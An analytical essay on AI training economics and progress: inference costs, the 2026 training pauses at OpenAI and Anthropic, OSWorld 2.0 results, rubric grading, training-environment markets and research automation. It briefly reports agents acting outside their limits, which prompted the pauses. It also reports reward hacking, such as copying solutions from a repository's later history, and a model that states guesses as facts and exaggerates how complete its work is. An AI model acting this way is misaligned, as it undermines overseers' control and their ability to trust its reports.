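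Ord is concerned that these costs recur with every use, whereas a developer pays for training once. He estimates that the first reasoning models needed about 30 times as many tokens to reach their best results. Reinforcement learning taught them to use longer reasoning well, and most of the improvement came from the extra length. Training on tool calls may have a similar effect, since a model that can use 500 calls well will cost more to run than one that stops after 50.

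Epoch AI agrees that running costs are significant but argues that they fall quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, which is equivalent to a fivefold reduction over a full year.

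Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. The savings come from cheaper hardware, more efficient software, shorter reasoning and smaller models that imitate larger ones. Epoch AI warns that small models trained by imitation tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, so the real reduction may be smaller.

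For forecasts, this means an ability can be demonstrated well before it is widely used. A single $10,000 run can set a benchmark record, but a company that wants the same work done a thousand times a day may have to wait until the price falls.

High running costs also give developers a reason to keep scaling up reinforcement learning after it becomes expensive. By Ord's estimates, ten times more reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as three times more running compute. For a developer that already spends equal amounts on pre-training and reinforcement learning, the tenfold increase costs an extra nine times the pre-training budget, while tripling the running compute costs an extra two times the running budget. The additional training is therefore cheaper if the developer spends more than 4.5 times as much on running the model as it did on pre-training. For the next tenfold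 increase, that threshold rises to 45 times, so reinforcement learning may well keep growing after its budget matches that of pre-training, but not for many more factors of ten.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their training in 2026, mostly after agents had acted outside their limits.

| Company | Dates | What the company paused or delayed |
|---|---|---|
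| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning of models for release |
| OpenAI | Until August 28 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, announced August 31 | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments |
| OpenAI | September 20 to October 1 | Training and internal use of its most capable models |
| Anthropic | At least six weeks, November to January | Pre-training of its next model |

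Heath (2026) reported the August pause in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and OpenAI detailed both August entries in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these temporary changes were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing.

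OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, ending an 11-day pause that began in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced this only on October 23.

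Anthropic's latest delay is different because it affects pre-training and did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company wanted better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. The delay doesn't stop Anthropic from applying more reinforcement learning to its existing models.

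The pauses have had little direct effect on compute so far. OpenAI's two pauses, one of two weeks and one of 11 days, add up to 25 days. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it grows by about 10% in that time, and by about 17% in six weeks. Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pauses could therefore matter much more for which company leads than for the long-run trend.

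New rules could slow development for longer. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. METR believes AI assistance is behind much of Anthropic's recent speed-up, and the wait would delay each new model's contribution by two weeks.

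OpenAI's security changes could also make some tool training harder. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI blocked internet access before resuming training, while The Tribune says access was restricted. A model can still practise searching on a stored copy of the web, but the copy has to contain the pages the model needs. The old copy of Wikipedia in Zhao and colleagues' experiments often lacked them.

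## Will the gains reach tasks that are hard to check or to repeat?

The gains have already reached some tasks that are hard to check or repeat, such as office work done through a screen and reports with no single right answer. But models still finish only a minority of these tasks without a mistake. Further progress depends on how well skills carry over from tasks that are easy to train on, and on how many other tasks developers can make easy to train on.

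In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the AI companies' "big research bet" that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will learn to make progress on open-ended work for weeks at a time, despite errors and ambiguity. Models need about a million times as much practice as people do, but supporters point out that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. They also think a model may not need to keep learning after its release if its context window can hold everything a new employee learns in six months.

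### A code repository and a live shop

Patel doubts the bet because training is cheap only if the task's result can be checked and the task is "grindable", his term for repeatable. A developer must be able to run it thousands of times from the same starting point.

A code repository meets both conditions. A developer can put identical copies in 1,000 containers, ask an agent in each to add the same missing feature, and run the same tests on every result. An order on Amazon's live site is just as easy to check, but the company would soon detect and block 1,000 agents going through the same checkout. Amazon has already sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping tool and blocked most AI agents from its site, according to Barber and Denain, who wrote about the supply of training environments for Epoch AI.

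Even a shop that allowed agents would change between attempts. Suppose a model tries eight times to buy a discounted coat, and the shop has only three left. The model takes the same sensible steps every time, but only the first three attempts succeed. Under GRPO, those three get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77, so training reinforces whatever small differences happened to set the first three apart. A developer who trains the model on a copy of the shop can restock the coat before each attempt.

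| Task | Can a developer check the result? | Can a developer repeat the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a feature to a program | Yes, with tests | Yes |
| Order a coat from a live shop | Yes | No |
| Write a memo based on a fixed set of documents | Only partly | Yes |
| Help a candidate win an election | Yes, after months | No |

The last row is one of Patel's examples, along with building a business and winning court cases. If a campaign tactic raised the chance of victory from 50% to 60%, a developer would need about 200 elections with the tactic and 200 without it to tell the effect from luck. No two of those elections would start from the same position. Patel concludes that models will need to learn from far fewer examples to get good at such work.

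### Is computer use still behind?

Patel's main example of a checkable field with slow progress is computer use, in which a model operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab, is a good test of this claim. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file expenses by reading the policy, finding receipts in an email account and matching them to bank records. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the agent has to do.

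The benchmark has two scores, and people who quote them don't always say which one they mean. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. The partial score is the average credit for a task's checkpoints, and the full-completion score is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint. An agent that gets everything right except the late email could earn most of the partial credit without completing the task. Epoch AI charts full completion, while Steel, a company that tracks published results, ranks models by partial score.

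The table combines the original results with later ones from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, and the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, which is run by Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark.

| Model | Source | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Yuan and colleagues | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yuan and colleagues | 20.6% | 54.8% |
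| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 72.6% |

The best full-completion score roughly doubled between June and September, and most of the improvement seems real, although the tasks also changed. Anthropic used a revised set from August and added its own fixes. Steel lists Anthropic's earlier partial scores as 55.7% for Opus 4.8 and 70.6% for Opus 5, so the revisions added about five points for Opus 5, while the change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 added about 15.

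However, small differences between developers mean little. Snorkel AI has two entries for Opus 5 at the same effort level that differ by 13 points in full completion, with no explanation. According to Steel, Astra's score comes from an offline subset of the tasks and a simulation of the model's speed, so it isn't comparable with the others.

Patel was right that computer use was far behind in June. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20 to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. By METR's central estimate, the older Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people 12 hours. Some of this gap comes from the tests, because METR's tasks have clear instructions, while in many OSWorld 2.0 tasks the agent has to find hidden information. But scores are rising so fast that it is hard to call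 progress in computer use slow any more.

Difficulty with screens doesn't explain most of the failures either. Yuan and colleagues found that agents could carry out individual actions well but forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. Avoiding these failures takes general skills for long work, and the bet is that models will learn those skills from other tasks.

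### How much carries over?

A clean test of transfer would be to train two copies of a model with equal compute, one on code alone and the other on code and office work, then compare them on office tasks that neither had seen. Frontier developers don't seem to have published such a test. Rising OSWorld 2.0 scores are no substitute, because developers also train models directly on computer use. Anthropic's review of its training data, for example, has a section on computer-use environments.

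Some smaller experiments suggest that skills carry over between related tasks. Zou and colleagues found that training on command-line work also helped with business workflows, though they used imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Training in Song and colleagues' synthetic environments helped on separate tool-use benchmarks.

Training on one kind of task doesn't always improve performance on others. When Wu and colleagues trained their largest model on travel planning, one of the rewards they tried made it worse at factual questions in other fields. A founder of a company that builds training environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create, but that training on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities.

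Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes METR's assessment of the model on different kinds of research work. The model did markedly better than Anthropic's earlier public models at speeding up the training of a small language model on a limited budget, where it could measure its progress. It was still below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR thinks Anthropic may have trained the model on tasks similar to speeding up training, so its strength there may reflect practice more than general research ability.

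Patel also doubts that training on short tasks prepares a model for long ones. He cites Dario Amodei's remark that performance may degrade when a model is trained with a short context and then run with a long one. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into this. He probably is, because Amodei was talking about the amount of text in the context window, and a long task can fit into a short window if the context is managed well.

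### Can a developer score work with no single right answer?

Developers can train models on open-ended work by having another model grade it. Dylan Patel and AJ (2025) pointed out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI had already done this for several models, both for deep research and for deciding which requests to refuse. They also warned that the method is volatile. GPT-4o became too flattering partly because OpenAI had trained it on users' preferences.

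The details of the rubric matter a lot. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes a model for work in finance, law, consulting and operations, with an example about a note to a company's board. A complete answer has to separate what the board can approve now from what the lawyers still have to clear. The company gives three complete answers and three incomplete ones, then compares three ways to grade them. If the six answers were attempts in a GRPO group with only this criterion, the advantages would be:

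| Criterion | Answers that pass | Resulting advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a particular phrase and puts the points in a particular order | One complete answer | +2.24 for that answer, −0.45 for the other five |
| Gives the board a "useful forecast update" | All six | Zero for every answer |
| Separates what the board can approve from what needs legal clearance | The three complete answers | +1 for the complete answers, −1 for the others |

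The first criterion penalises two good answers as much as the incomplete ones, and the second teaches the model nothing.

Paper Instruments reports that reinforcement learning raised the scores of the open-weight GLM-5.3 Flash on six knowledge-work benchmarks by a fairly modest 4.1 points on average. On the company's internal tests, the trained model outscored Claude Fable 5 and cost $0.13 per task, compared with $8.19 for Claude Fable 5. These are the company's own figures, and a model trained on rubrics may learn what graders look for as well as how to do the work.

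Paper Instruments considered training on real users' sessions, as Patel recommends. He estimates that 30 to 50% of a developer's compute goes to running models for users, and considers it a waste that models don't learn from this. The company found two obstacles, which closely match the two conditions for cheap training. Repeating a session requires reconstructing the user's files and software exactly, and scoring it requires knowing what the user meant. Someone who asks for the top ten medical technology companies might mean the top ten by revenue, and a rubric based on that session would penalise an equally valid list by market value. The company decided to generate all its tasks synthetically instead.

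Independent tests of open-ended work show a similar gap between partial and full success. In Harvey AI's Legal Agent Benchmark, a model produces legal documents from a set of files, and a judge model checks them against expert-written criteria. In Anthropic's own run, Claude Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria but met all of them on only 19.1% of tasks. Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, tested the model on 120 unpublished tasks, where it met 93.3% of the criteria and met all of them on 16.7% of tasks.

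The median task in Anthropic's run had 56 criteria, so at a pass rate of 90.8% the model would miss about five of them. A lawyer could correct the document quickly once those five were known, but finding them requires reviewing the whole document, which may take much of the time the model saved.

### What do environments cost, and who makes them?

A developer can make more tasks repeatable by paying for copies of real websites and programs. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a website copy at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds to train its ChatGPT Agent. One of the 18 people Barber and Denain consulted at environment companies and AI developers said that an accurate copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000.

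A copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, so even a $300,000 copy costs $1,000 per task if it supports 300. The tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000 each. At $1,000 each, a million tasks would cost $1 billion. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each training task, which would add $2.4 billion for a million tasks.

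The largest developers can afford these sums. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026.

Specialised start-ups build many of the environments, and older data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor now sell them too. AI developers also have their own teams to build them, partly to keep their training priorities secret. Some developers work with the companies whose software they want their models to use, although Barber and Denain could only infer that these partnerships include building environments. An exclusive contract costs about four to five times as much as one that lets the supplier sell the same environment to others.

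Good training tasks seem harder to buy than large numbers of tasks. The interviewees' greatest concern was reward hacking, such as a model that finds the solution to a programming task in the repository's later history. One researcher complained that many website copies are built with AI-generated code and are too buggy to use for training. Several interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and suppliers struggled to manage enough skilled people to write them.

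Models can already build simple environments, as DeepSeek's synthetic ones show, but realistic long tasks are harder to create. Yuan and colleagues had a language model propose tasks for OSWorld 2.0, but many proposals had unrealistic files, strung together unrelated operations or left loopholes in the scoring. They used the proposals only for ideas, and about 90% of the finished tasks came from their own trained annotators. Paper Instruments is more confident in synthetic tasks, but it has not shown in a direct comparison that they match expert-written ones.

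Even if skills carried over poorly between fields, a developer could keep buying training environments for one valuable field after another, which could cover a lot of office work. This wouldn't help much with elections or new businesses, where an environment would have to simulate how thousands of people would react.

### Would better environments cause a jump in progress?

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that the sudden jump some people expect from replacing poor environments with good ones is unlikely, because better environments are already part of the trend. Developers were improving their environments in 2024 and 2025, which probably caused much of the progress in those years. Further improvements may be necessary just to keep progress at the same rate.

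One reply Greenblatt considers is that developers have only recently begun to take environments seriously, so most of the benefit is still to come. He answers that developers have to take the extra effort from other work that was probably almost as useful. Another reply is that companies have been botching their largest training runs and will progress much faster once they stop. He thinks fixing this would be worth at most a fourfold increase in effective compute, or about half a year of progress.

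A more serious possibility is that models will learn to build good environments for themselves, creating a feedback loop. Greenblatt thinks a person needs a few days to design a new kind of environment, so a model would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours to do it mostly alone. In 2025, he guessed that this was about three years away. He expects the effect to be gradual because models would help people build environments long before then.

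Patel is sceptical of runaway progress for a related reason. In the introduction to his 2026 debate with Greenblatt (*Ryan Greenblatt*), he says he believes that data from human experts underlies most current progress and would become a bottleneck. If he is right, automated research would still have to wait for people to supply expertise that models lack.

Evidence since then mostly supports Greenblatt's view that there would be no sustained jump. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen at a steady rate since September 2024, while spending on environments grew rapidly. Anthropic's own version of the index did jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Later models have stayed above the old trend line by a similar margin, so Anthropic regards the jump as a one-time event rather than a permanent acceleration. We can't tell from this index whether better environments caused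 the jump.

### What happens in the laboratories' own research?

AI research includes both checkable tasks, such as making a program faster, and decisions that take weeks to test. The rising success rate of OpenAI's agents on its researchers' tasks suggests that the gains reach real work, but Naam sees almost no improvement in the same record where reliability matters. Both can be true if agents have become more successful at hard tasks but still fail unpredictably on easy ones.

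Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 meaningfully accelerates its research but is not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Its staff say the model states guesses as facts, exaggerates how complete its work is, fails to verify important claims and ignores key instructions. Some of these faults closely resemble those Yuan and colleagues found in office work, which suggests that they come from the model's general tendencies rather than from any one field.

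METR expects the model to speed up researchers noticeably but not to automate frontier projects that last several weeks, because much of that work provides little feedback and requires judgement. Productivity surveys can exaggerate the benefit. Anthropic's technical staff estimated in April that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that it sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two. METR suspects that the staff overestimated even their own productivity gains.

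Anthropic has also made some of this work repeatable. In its internal test CoBench, a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, messages and documents from a past date and has to diagnose a problem that engineers later solved. A judge model compares the diagnosis with the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scores below that.

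Other companies could turn their own records into tasks in the same way, for training as well as testing. A snapshot works for diagnosis because all the evidence already exists. But if a model proposes an experiment the engineers didn't run, the records won't contain its result, so somebody has to run the experiment.
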